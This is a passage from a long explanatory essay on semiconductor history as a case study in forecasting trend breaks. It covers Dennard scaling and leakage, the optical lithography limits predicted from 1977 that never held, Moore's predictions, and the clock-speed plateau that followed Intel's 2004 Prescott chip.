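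The full account is in Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator. Divide all the voltages by k too, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The field across the insulator is voltage divided by thickness, so it stays the same. The rest follows from that:

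- Electrons in an unchanged field move at the same speed, and there are as many of them under each square micrometre of gate. The channel is k times narrower, so the current I falls by k.
- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so C falls by k.
- The delay CV/I changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k), so it falls by k.
- The power VI changes by (1/k)(1/k), so it falls by k².
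- Each transistor takes up k² times less area, so k² times as many fit on the same chip.

Power per area is the number of transistors per area times the power each one uses. The number of transistors per area rises by k² and the power each one uses falls by k², so power per area does not change. Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

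Chipmakers usually shrink the length and width of transistors by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, because that fits about twice as many in the same area. A hypothetical chip with 10 million transistors might run at 500 MHz and 2.5 volts and use 40 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size would have 20 million transistors and run at 700 MHz and 1.8 volts. It would do 2.8 times as much switching per second and still use about 40 watts.

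To test the rule, the IBM group built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick, a scaling factor of five. When they plotted the small transistor's measurements with the voltage and current scales reduced by five, the curves nearly matched those of the large one. (They thought the exactness of the match in current was partly luck.)

Critchlow quotes Dennard recalling that when he presented the work in 1972, people in the audience laughed at the idea of a transistor with a 20-nanometre insulator. Many engineers thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. By 1998 manufacturers were bringing out chips with insulators about 4 nanometres thick.

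### The current that never quite stops

A transistor does not turn off completely. Below the threshold voltage, a small current called leakage still flows from source to drain. Dennard and colleagues measured it and wrote that it "does not scale as desired".

The reason is heat. When a transistor is off, the gate maintains an energy barrier between the source and the drain. Electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies, and a few have enough to get over the barrier. The number that do falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, which depends on the threshold voltage Vₜ. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, gives the leakage current as

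I_off = I₀ · e^(−qVₜ / (m·k_B·T))

Here I₀ is the current at the threshold, q is the charge on an electron, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The factor m measures how well the gate controls the channel. It is 1 for a perfect gate and about 1.2 or 1.3 in practice. In powers of ten, the same formula is

I_off = I₀ · 10^(−Vₜ / S), where S = 2.3 · m · k_B·T / q

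S is the voltage change that alters leakage tenfold. At room temperature k_B·T/q is about 26 millivolts, so S is at least about 60 millivolts. At that limit, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts raises leakage by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46.

Chips run hot and their gates are imperfect, so real transistors turn off less sharply than ideal ones at room temperature. At 100°C, Taur's figure is about a tenfold increase in leakage for each 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. This is less than 46-fold, but the leakage starts from a higher level. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, an ideal transistor at room temperature cuts the current 100,000-fold when it turns off, while a real one at 100°C cuts it only about 1,000-fold.

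S does not depend on the size of the transistor, so leakage grows exponentially each time engineers follow the rule and divide the threshold by k. Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by k as well. For their factor of five, that would mean running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213°C. They pointed out that electrons would move more easily in such cold silicon, so the current would no longer follow the rule. They accepted the exception for chips at room temperature.

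The 1974 paper considered both leakage and the threshold voltage, although a common account, repeated in Gropp's lecture slides *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, says that Dennard scaling ignored them. The paper discussed leakage as a problem for memory chips, which store each bit as a charge that can leak away through a switched-off transistor. It did not present leakage as a source of heat.

That was reasonable at the time, because chips had so few transistors. Taur calculates that on a chip with 100 million transistors, each should leak no more than a few tens of nanoamperes. At 30 nanoamperes each, the whole chip leaks 3 amperes and wastes 3 watts at a supply of 1 volt. Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts raises the waste to 30 watts, and lowering it by 200 millivolts raises it to 300 watts. A chip with 10,000 transistors could leak 10,000 times as much per transistor before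 it wasted the same 3 watts.

### Why the voltage had to stop falling

Taur estimates that leakage keeps the threshold voltage of a fast chip from going much below 0.2 volts. If the threshold stays fixed there, lowering the supply voltage reduces the current through a switched-on transistor, because that current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. In the simple model that Dennard and colleagues used, current is proportional to (V − Vₜ)², where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the threshold.

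Suppose a chip runs at 1.2 volts with a threshold of 0.3 volts, and engineers shrink its dimensions by a factor of 1.4. Under the rule, the voltages fall to 0.86 and 0.21, and the transistors switch 40% faster. If the threshold has to stay at 0.3, the current is a quarter lower than under the rule, and the transistors switch only 5% faster. After a second such shrink, they would be about 10% slower than the originals. This is why a minimum threshold also sets a minimum supply voltage, which Taur put at about 1 volt.

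*A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) revisits the problem with figures from real products. In 90-nanometre chips, which had supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power. Lowering both voltages again in the next generation would have added more leakage power than it saved elsewhere, so a chip of a given performance would have used more power in total. Lower voltages were still possible, and in 1972 two engineers had described slow circuits that ran on 0.2 volts, but lowering the voltage no longer helped anyone who wanted a fast chip.

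If engineers keep shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage, heat quickly becomes a problem. The table shows the effect of one generation of shrinking when k is 1.4 and the clock frequency rises by the same factor. Each number is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Dennard's rule | Constant voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor length and width | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage V | 0.71 | 1 |
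| Capacitance C | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch CV² | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency f | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor CV²f | 0.51 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.96 |

At constant voltage, power per area doubles each generation and quadruples over two, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar also projected. High-end processors already used 50 to 100 watts in 2002, according to Taur, so two more generations on the same area of silicon would have taken them to 200 to 400 watts. Holding the clock frequency constant slows the increase in power per area to 40% a generation if all the extra transistors are in use.

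Cooling a chip tests whether thermal energy is the cause. Dennard, Cai and Kumar describe test circuits redesigned to run at −50°C. The circuits worked at much lower voltages without losing speed, and the product of power and delay improved about 2.5-fold. Refrigeration has never been widely used because it costs money and uses power.

### How closely the industry followed the rule

Manufacturers shrank transistors roughly as the rule prescribed but did not lower the voltage in step. In the early 1970s they settled on a 5-volt supply because their chips had to work with an older family of logic chips that used 5 volts. Critchlow writes that they kept it for at least 15 years, while transistors continued to shrink.

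They could do this partly because 5 volts was low to begin with. The 5-micrometre transistor that Dennard's group started from could run at up to 20 volts, and their 1-micrometre version at up to 4. Companies that used 5 volts in the 1970s were therefore running large transistors well below their limit, and that margin disappeared as transistors approached 1 micrometre in the 1980s. Insulators also improved and could withstand stronger electric fields. The industry's move to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no current except when it switches, allowed another few years at 5 volts.

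By the mid-1980s, engineers were seriously discussing a move to 3.3 volts. Systems and marketing people resisted because the industry had invested so much in 5-volt parts. Around 1990, heat and worries about reliability forced the change. Leading chips then went from 3.3 volts to 2.5 and 1.8 within a decade.

Even in those years, voltage fell more slowly than the rule prescribes. If a 5-volt transistor shrinks from 1 micrometre to 0.15 micrometres, the rule lowers its voltage to 0.75 volts, but chips of about that size used 1.8 volts. Dennard, Cai and Kumar found that over many generations, voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of the transistor's length. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, estimates that it fell somewhat faster, in proportion to the length to the power 0.7. If clock frequency rose by a factor of k each generation, power per area rose by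 40% a generation on the square-root estimate and by 22% on Kogge's. Chips therefore never quite achieved the constant power density described in the 1974 paper, and they got hotter during the years when the rule supposedly held.

Dennard, Cai and Kumar believe that designers lowered the voltage this slowly to keep performance growing smoothly without a rapid rise in leakage. If so, the exception affected chip design long before it stopped scaling.

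### A known cause without a date

In April 1995, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi of IBM published *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, a forecast for the next ten years that assumed a new generation would arrive every three years. They described one path that put speed first and another that gave up some speed to save power, and lowered the supply voltage to 1 volt for transistors smaller than 0.1 micrometres. They expected transistors to become about seven times faster than the 5-volt ones of the day. On the high-speed path, power per area would rise fourfold.

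They also warned that lowering the threshold would cause "a substantial rise in standby power", the power a chip uses when nothing is switching. Designers would have to give up some performance or change their methods, they wrote. But they judged that leakage, including current that tunnels through the gate insulator, would stay manageable until about 2004.

This was a very good forecast of continued growth. The 90-nanometre chips did run at 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage did become serious at about that point. However, 2004 was only the end of the ten-year forecast period. The forecast was that leakage would not stop progress by then, and it included no prediction that leakage would stop progress afterwards.

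In 1999 Critchlow, who was close to the work, wrote that silicon's limitations would bring diminishing returns at some point, but "when this will happen is not clear", because people had always found ways around them. Designers had recently learned to tolerate more leakage, and could use lower threshold voltages than had seemed practical a few years earlier. Critchlow expected the 1974 paper to remain useful for another decade.

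The paper also described a second limit, in the wiring. Thinner wires have more resistance, so a signal does not cross a shrunken wire any faster, even though the transistors at each end speed up. Manufacturers dealt with this by adding layers of thicker wiring and, in the late 1990s, by switching to copper. In 1974 nobody could have known which of the two limits would be the binding constraint.

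Even a forecaster who had picked leakage as the cause, and somehow knew that thresholds would stop at 0.2 volts, would have got the date wrong by following the rule. The IBM group's first 1-micrometre transistor had a threshold of 0.4 volts, so the rule would have let it shrink by a factor of two, to 0.5 micrometres, which the industry reached in the mid-1990s. The group's improved version had a threshold of 0.9 volts, which gives a limit of 0.22 micrometres, reached in the late 1990s. Both dates are five to ten years too early, because manufacturers kept voltages above the rule and accepted hotter chips. The cause of the break had been published thirty years earlier, but predicting the date also required guessing how much heat the industry would tolerate.

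## Chip limits that were predicted and did not bind, 1970s to 1990s

Leakage turned out to be a real limit, but in the 1970s and 1980s most engineers who worried about the future of chips were concerned that the wavelengths of light were too long to print much smaller circuits. From 1977 onwards, experts predicted the smallest feature size that light could print, and manufacturers repeatedly printed smaller features.

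### How light prints a chip

Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and pattern it using optical lithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine called an aligner positions a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and shines light through it to project the pattern onto the resist. A developing chemical then washes away the resist that the light has hit. The manufacturer etches the bare patches or deposits material on them, then strips off the remaining resist. In the early 1990s a chip could need twenty rounds of this, each lined up precisely with the earlier ones.

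Light spreads out after passing through the mask, and a lens catches only part of it, so the image is always a little blurred. The smallest feature an aligner can print is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The process factor k₁ covers most of the rest, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls each step. A manufacturer can therefore print finer features with a shorter wavelength, a larger aperture or a lower k₁.

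Larger apertures have a drawback. The image is sharp only within a certain distance of the ideal plane, and this depth of focus is

D = k₂ · λ / NA²

with k₂ about 0.5. Real wafers are bumpy, so manufacturers need some depth to work with. Halving the wavelength halves both R and D, but doubling the aperture halves R and cuts D to a quarter.

### The limit of 1977

The best account of what went wrong is Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a 1994 working paper published in a journal in 1995. Henderson collected data on every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry.

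In 1977, when experts first confidently announced the limit, they assumed a numerical aperture of about 0.167 and a k₁ of about 1. With the 436-nanometre light that aligners then used, these values give a smallest feature of 2.6 micrometres. The experts thought wavelengths could come down to about 240 nanometres, which would reduce the smallest feature to 1.44 micrometres (1.0 × 0.24 / 0.167). They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over by the end of the 1980s. Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* reports that scientists in the 1970s believed in a similar limit of 1.25 micrometres.

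There were two reasons for assuming an aperture of 0.167. The leading aligners focused light with curved mirrors, and it was very hard to give those a larger aperture. Perkin-Elmer, which made them, had turned to mirrors after building a machine with lenses that its own designers thought nobody could manufacture in quantity, according to Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip*. The other reason was focus. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, and dividing the two formulas gives

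D / R = k₂ / (k₁ · NA)

With k₂ at 0.5 and k₁ at 1, a depth of focus three times the feature size requires a numerical aperture of 0.167. The wavelength cancels out of this ratio, so shortening it would not make the ratio worse. On these assumptions, a shorter wavelength was the only way to print smaller features, and it could reduce them only to 1.44 micrometres.

This arithmetic is correct, but the experts assumed that only the wavelength could change. In 1978 manufacturers began selling aligners that used glass lenses, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them. Nikon and Canon soon entered the industry and made lenses with apertures that had seemed out of reach a few years earlier. Chipmakers also learned to work with less depth of focus, and by the early 1990s the best of them needed a ratio of only about one to one. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁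 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

The table applies Henderson's figures one change at a time, keeping the wavelength at 240 nanometres.

| Change | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of 1977 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Better lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Depth-of-focus ratio of 1:1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control, in factories | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
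| Better resists and control, in laboratories | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

(The lenses and the focus requirement really had to change together, since an aperture of 0.43 gives a depth of focus only 1.2 times the feature size.)

By about 2010 the best optical machines used light of 193 nanometres and had a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35. With k₁ near 0.27, they could print lines 0.039 micrometres wide, 37 times finer than the limit predicted in 1977. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of 1.24 to this improvement, the larger aperture a factor of 8, and the lower k₁ a factor of 3.7. The experts had treated the aperture and k₁ as constants.

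Experts did not become more cautious as the limits they predicted proved wrong. According to SemiWiki, a trade site, the X-ray programmes were based on the assumption that optical lithography could not go below 0.25 micrometres. In 1994 Henderson reported that industry experts now put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres, which at the rate of progress then meant replacing optical lithography within three or four years, but this prediction was also wrong.

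Henderson argues that people in the industry had spent years making small improvements to one design. Their beliefs about lenses, resists and customers had become so familiar that they no longer recognized them as assumptions, and they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography by the wavelength of light, and the limit would have looked predictable from the formula.

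Henderson's study is good evidence of how predicted limits fail to bind, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general, because she chose this technology for having lasted unexpectedly long.

### A billion dollars for the successor

Firms spent heavily on X-ray lithography because they believed optical lithography had no future. IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in it, according to Henderson. In 1997, Semiconductor Digest put X-ray spending over about 15 years at roughly a billion dollars, so the total is uncertain. One American project planned to sell X-ray systems into a market its backers expected to exceed $1.5 billion by 1994, but it ended in bankruptcy, according to *Large-Scale Diode-Array Laser Technology for X-Ray Lithography*.

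The progress of optical lithography only partly explains why X-ray lithography failed. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied ten generations of lithography equipment from 1972 to 2009 and concluded that the X-ray method failed largely because of its own difficulties. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the final pattern, whereas optical masks were typically five times larger and therefore much easier to make accurately. X-ray masks were also fragile, and strong enough X-ray sources were extremely expensive. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the time Henderson wrote, a machine needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

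These experts wrongly predicted the end of optical lithography, but they mostly expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it and chip features to keep shrinking. Features did keep shrinking, so the predictions were false alarms about optical lithography but correct about feature size, though for the wrong reason. Anyone who heard "optical lithography ends at 1.4 micrometres" and concluded that Moore's law would end there was also assuming that no successor would work.

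Chipmakers began using a successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, in volume production in 2019, about thirty years later than the experts of 1977 expected. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which physicists used to call soft X-rays.

### How small can a transistor be?

Other limits concerned the transistor itself. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, asked the Caltech physicist Carver Mead whether tunnelling, in which electrons pass through an insulator that should block them, would limit how small transistors could get. Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen published their full answer in 1972. Mead recalled to Courtland, in *Q&A*, that they found transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the size anyone had thought possible. The Computer History Museum's *1974* gives the minimum dimension of IBM's memory chips that year as 5 micrometres,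 so Mead and Hoeneisen's limit left room for a thirtyfold reduction.

Manufacturers went below 150 nanometres around 2000. Mead and Hoeneisen had given no date, so their result doesn't count as a false alarm, and in 1972 it implied that the limit was a long way off. They also stated that the limit assumed engineers would only make transistors smaller and lower the voltage. That assumption stopped holding when later transistors used new insulating materials and gates that wrap around the channel.

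The table lists several of Moore's own expectations, which he was unusually open about. He described them in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) and in a talk to chip designers, *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003).

| When Moore believed it | Expected limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1968 | Insulators no thinner than 100 nanometres | A couple of nanometres by 2003 |
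| When aligners used visible light | Features of 1 micrometre | Passed in the late 1980s |
| After the move to ultraviolet | Features of 0.25 micrometres | Passed in the late 1990s |
| 1995 | 0.18 micrometres with conventional optics | 90-nanometre chips in production by 2003 |

The insulator estimate was a reasonable calculation with a wrong premise. Moore had assumed that atoms land on the silicon at random, which would leave weak spots in a thin layer, but the insulator grows by a chemical reaction that keeps it even. In 1995 he admitted that people had said similar things about 1 micrometre, but he thought the problems with materials were fundamental this time, because almost everything absorbs light of the wavelengths needed. Eight years later he described factories printing 50-nanometre lines with 193-nanometre light, and joked that they were breaking the laws of physics.

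Moore's 1995 paper also gave an economic argument. A production tool had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The industry could pay for this only by growing, and on its existing trend it would account for 1% of world output by 2005 and all of it by the middle of the century. Moore concluded that revenue growth would have to slow and that the pace of technology would then depend on how much money was available. Revenue growth did slow, and SPIE's *FAB Expectations* gives worldwide sales of about $250 billion for 2008, around 0.4% of world output. But technology sped up after the paper, with a new generation of chips every two years instead of every three.

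### A slowdown that Moore did predict

Moore made his most successful forecast of a break in 1975. In 1965 he had extended a line through a few data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975, which it roughly did. He then attributed that growth to bigger chips, finer features, and what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's area.

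About half of the growth had come from cleverness. But the most complex chip of 1975, a type of memory called a CCD, had its working devices packed side by side, so there was no wasted space left to remove. Only the other two causes could continue, so Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. The reasoning is the same as in the printing press example.

Moore assumed that annual doubling would continue for another five years because Intel had larger CCD memories in development. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging material was erasing stored data, and that CCDs were especially vulnerable. The new memories never went on sale, and growth slowed immediately. Moore later said he had got the date wrong because he relied on "too much information".

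Moore's predicted rate was close. Chips went from about 32,000 components in 1975 to about 64 million around 1995, which is eleven doublings, or one every 22 months. Under the scoring rules used here, Moore predicted the break. He got the direction and cause right and the rate nearly right, but missed the date by five years. He did this by asking which source of growth had run out, and he didn't need to know the ultimate limit of any source.

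### What extrapolation predicted

Forecasters who ignored the limits did fairly well on feature size. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, noted that features had shrunk by about 13% a year since 1958, and projected sizes of 0.5 micrometres in the early 1990s and 0.1 micrometres around 2000. The industry reached 0.5 on time and 0.1 about three years late. Forecasts based on the wavelength of light were much less accurate.

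In 1989, Intel engineers extrapolated twenty years of data to predict that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors, run at over 250 MHz and carry out over 750 million instructions a second. The Pentium 4, which Intel launched in November 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at up to 1.5 GHz. The forecast was about a fifth too high for transistor count and too low by a factor of about six for clock speed.

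*Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports that clock speeds flattened in the mid-1980s, picked up again with the move to CMOS circuits, and rose fiftyfold over the following decade. It attributes a factor of about 13 to faster transistors and other manufacturing improvements, and a factor of about 4 to changes in processor design. Reaching 250 MHz from the 25 MHz of Intel's new processor in 1989 would have taken growth of 23% a year, while actual growth was about 45%. Extrapolation missed this upward break in the trend. A causal forecast could have caught it only by predicting the improvements in both manufacturing and design, which Intel failed to do even though it was about to make them.

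### Limits from physics and limits from design

The 1977 limit came from an optical formula, but it would hold only while engineers kept a particular design. Physics allowed much smaller features. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, k₁ can't fall below 0.25, because the lens has to catch at least two beams from the mask to form a pattern. The aperture can't exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air. At the experts' wavelength of 240 nanometres, these bounds give a limit in air of 0.06 micrometres, 24 times smaller than the one they announced.

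A forecaster who used only that physical limit, and assumed that features would shrink by 13% a year from 2.6 micrometres in 1977, would have expected trouble around 2004. Within a few years of that date, chipmakers started putting water under the lens, which raised the largest possible aperture to 1.44. They later got around the limit on k₁ as well, by printing a single layer in two or more exposures. The physical limit therefore also depended on conditions, namely air under the lens and one exposure per layer, though these were harder to change.

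The most general limits tend to be too distant to help predict when a trend will end. SpaceRef's *A map for the future* reports that James Meindl and Jeffrey Davis derived a minimum energy for switching between 0 and 1 that depends only on temperature. It is k_B·T·ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor gate with a capacitance of one femtofarad at 1.5 volts, plausible figures for 2000, uses nearly 800,000 times as much. Meindl and Davis also described less absolute limits, which depend on assumptions about devices and circuits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) compares loose limits with tight ones and describes how engineers got around some of them.

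Limits specific enough to give a date are hard to use in causal forecasting because they usually contain design assumptions, which engineers work to change. Forecasters can guard against this by listing every term they hold constant and checking who is trying to change it. By 1980 a forecaster could have found several companies working on lenses. Predicted cost floors for batteries need the same check because they usually assume a particular chemistry. Leakage was different because no new lens or resist could change the thermal energy of electrons.

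### Why later warnings were easy to ignore

By the 1990s people in the industry had learned to distrust predictions of limits. Moore wrote in 1995 that he had "learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock". When the industry's own forecasts showed a "red brick wall" of problems with no known solutions, Meindl told SpaceNews that the wall was serious, but that the industry had generally been in that position and had always needed inventions nobody could predict.

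This distrust was partly rational. Suppose a manager initially considers every success rate for such warnings equally likely. After n false alarms and no correct warnings, the manager should give the next one a 1 in (n + 2) chance of being right. After four false alarms, that chance is one in six. Firms also had a practical reason to assume progress would continue, since a company that stopped investing because of a false alarm would fall behind competitors that ignored it.

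However, the calculation treats each warning as a separate test, but the warnings about optical lithography repeated much the same mistake about lenses, resists and users. If they are counted as one error, the chance becomes one in three. More importantly, bad forecasts about lithography are weak evidence for judging a warning based on heat, which is what several engineers gave between 1999 and 2001.

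Moore's 2003 talk is an example of this discounting. He said that supply voltages would probably reach a limit at around one volt, but immediately added that he had been wrong about many of the other limits he had suspected. His voltage prediction was about right, and that limit was a large part of why clock speeds stalled soon afterwards.

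## The clock-speed plateau and who foresaw it, 1999 to 2012

When Moore gave that talk, in February 2003, growth in clock speeds had already begun to slow. The table shows the fastest PC processor Intel was selling at various dates.

| Date | Processor | Clock speed (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 486 | 0.025 |
| 1992 | 486DX2 | 0.066 |
| November 1995 | Pentium Pro | 0.2 |
| March 2000 | Pentium III | 1.0 |
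| November 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 |
| November 2002 | Pentium 4 | 3.06 |
| November 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 |
| June 2014 | Core i7-4790K | 4.4 |
| March 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 |

Clock speed grew by 48% a year from 1995 to late 2002, by 11% a year over the next two years, and by about 2.5% a year over the following twenty. The 2.5% figure overstates the growth in sustained speed, since recent chips reach their top speed only in short bursts on one or two cores. The 2024 chip's 6.2 GHz still appears to be the highest rated speed of any PC processor on sale in 2026.

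Before the break, clock speeds rose unusually fast. According to *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution*, designers raised them by up to 100-fold per decade to keep performance growing, because they had stopped finding ways to get much more work out of each clock cycle.

### What happened at Intel in 2004

In February 2004 Intel began selling Prescott, the first Pentium 4 made on its 90-nanometre process (Intel, 2004). Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors should have used less power at the same speed. But at 3.4 GHz Prescott was rated at 103 watts, compared with 89 watts for the 130-nanometre chip it replaced.

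On 7 May Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, along with its server version, Jayhawk. The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* suggested that Intel had decided to rethink its designs because of Prescott's heat before putting several processors on one chip. Intel already had an alternative in the Pentium M, a laptop processor that performed about as well as a Pentium 4 at a much lower clock speed. But an Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the decision, and that the company wanted to bring out dual-core chips sooner. IT World Canada also mentioned reports that Tejas and Jayhawk drew even more power than Prescott.

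Later that year Intel also cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had promised. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* quotes an analyst who thought Intel would have sold only a few thousand, too few to justify the testing. The article also gives heat and power as another likely reason.

A dual-core chip has two complete processors, called cores. Two slow cores can do more work than one fast core while using about the same power. Switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. A higher frequency usually requires a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of clock speed. A core that runs at 80% of full speed on 80% of the voltage uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work, if the software can divide the job between them. Intel and AMD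 both began selling dual-core PC processors in 2005.

The limit on chip power was partly economic. According to a 2013 report by Sandia National Laboratories, cheap air cooling was sufficient as chip power rose from about one watt to over a hundred, but much higher power required methods such as liquid cooling, which cost a lot more.

### A forecast from gate delays

In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues at the University of Texas published the best forecast of the break, in *Clock Rate versus IPC*. (IPC is the number of instructions a processor completes per clock cycle.) They started from how a clock cycle is used.

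A processor handles instructions on an assembly line called a pipeline. At each tick of the clock, every stage passes its result to the next, so the clock can't tick faster than the slowest stage can work. Engineers can raise the clock speed by making the transistors faster or by dividing the work into more, smaller stages.

To separate these two effects, Agarwal and colleagues measured the clock cycle in FO4 delays. One FO4 delay is the time a standard logic gate takes to drive four copies of itself. It gets shorter as transistors shrink, so the number of FO4 delays in a cycle shows how much work a stage does, whatever the technology. Write n for that number and d for the length of one delay. Then

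clock speed = 1 / (n · d), where d ≈ 360 picoseconds × gate length in micrometres.

Intel's 486DX2 of 1992 had a cycle of 53 FO4 delays. With 0.8-micrometre transistors, each delay d is 288 picoseconds, so the formula gives 66 MHz. The Pentium III of 2000 had a cycle of 15 delays and 0.18-micrometre transistors, for which the formula gives 1.03 GHz. Both results match the speeds at which Intel sold the chips.

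In those eight years, faster gates contributed a factor of 4.4, or about 20% a year, and deeper pipelines a factor of 3.5, or about 17% a year. Gates could keep getting faster as long as transistors shrank, but pipelines were close to a limit. A fast circuit takes 5.5 FO4 delays to add two 64-bit numbers, and the processor needs more time to store the result and send it back for the next addition. Agarwal and colleagues thought that eight FO4 delays per cycle would be hard to reach and that fewer might be impossible.

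The date of the break follows from these numbers. Going from 15 delays to 8 at 17% a year takes

ln(15/8) / ln(1.17) = 4.0 years,

which means that deeper pipelines would stop helping in about 2004. Agarwal and colleagues did not publish this date, but they did write that designers would "soon" be unable to sustain growth of 50% a year, and that clock speeds would then rise only as fast as gates improved, at 12 to 17% a year.

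They predicted the break, and their figures give the right date. By comparison, the Lindy rule would have given the trend only a 15% chance of breaking between 2000 and 2005, since Intel sold its first processor in 1971. But they overestimated growth after the break, which fell to about 2.5% a year rather than the 12 to 17% they predicted.

The next table compares several forecasts for 2014. The roadmap is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared forecast and list of targets. Agarwal and colleagues calculated clock speeds for an aggressive case, with cycles of 8 FO4 delays, and a conservative case, with cycles of 16.

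| For 2014 | Clock speed (GHz) |
|---|---|
| Growth of 50% a year from 1 GHz in 2000 | 290 |
| 1999 roadmap | 13.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 8 delays | 9.92 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 16 delays | 4.96 |
| Intel's fastest PC processor | 4.4 |

Extrapolation was too high by a factor of 66 and the roadmap by a factor of three, while the conservative case was only 13% off, partly by luck. The conservative case put clock speed at 1.34 GHz in 2002 and 1.74 GHz in 2005, but Intel was selling chips more than twice as fast in both years. The forecast started too low and kept rising while actual speeds stayed nearly flat, so the two happened to meet around 2014. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't say which of their three cases was most likely, although they called the roadmap's clock speeds "highly unlikely".

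### The wrong cause, or half of the right one

Agarwal and colleagues spent most of their paper on the other limit described in 1974, which is that wires do not get faster as they shrink. They calculated that the delay along a 5-millimetre wire would rise from 170 picoseconds in the 250-nanometre generation to 390 picoseconds in the 35-nanometre generation, even in the thick top layer of wiring. At 10 GHz, a cycle lasts 100 picoseconds. With a cycle of eight FO4 delays, a signal on a 35-nanometre chip could reach less than 0.4% of the chip's area in one cycle.

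Faster clocks would therefore leave processors waiting for data. In simulations of 18 standard test programs, a processor with a 13.5 GHz clock did hardly any more work than one at 5 GHz, because it spent so many cycles fetching data from its own memory. The best simulated design improved performance by a factor of 7.4 over 17 years, or 12.5% a year. At the 1990s rate, performance would have risen 1,720-fold over the same period.

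Agarwal and colleagues did not model power. If the pipeline limit had been the only one, clock speeds would have kept rising with gate speed, by about 15 to 20% a year. Gates did keep improving, and Sandia found that the roadmap's old clock projections still described the transistors fairly well. But real processors were expected to run about ten times slower than the transistors allowed, because of power and other design limits. The end of deeper pipelines therefore accounts for about half of the fall in clock growth, and factors missing from the model, mainly power, account for the rest. Even this split may overstate the pipeline's share, since power was also a reason to avoid deep pipelines. Intel went back to shallower pipelines after Tejas.

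The 12.5% ceiling was too low, since single-core performance on standard benchmarks grew by roughly 25% a year from 2000 to 2014. Part of the error came from the years before 2004, when clock speeds rose faster than in any of the researchers' three cases. They had limited the claim to conventional designs and expected new research to beat it somewhat, but the gap was large. Their advice to designers was better. They wrote that large single cores had no long-term future and that processors would have to be divided into separate regions, which is roughly what multicore chips are.

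### Two forecasts from inside Intel

Intel's managers had more information about future chips than anyone in Texas. Yu (1996), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, set out what Intel's head of microprocessor products expected over the next ten years:

| | Yu's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, 2000 | 0.9 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Transistors, 2000 | 40 million | 42 million |
| Clock speed, 2006 | 4 GHz | 2.9 GHz for the new Core 2, 3.8 GHz for the old Pentium 4 |
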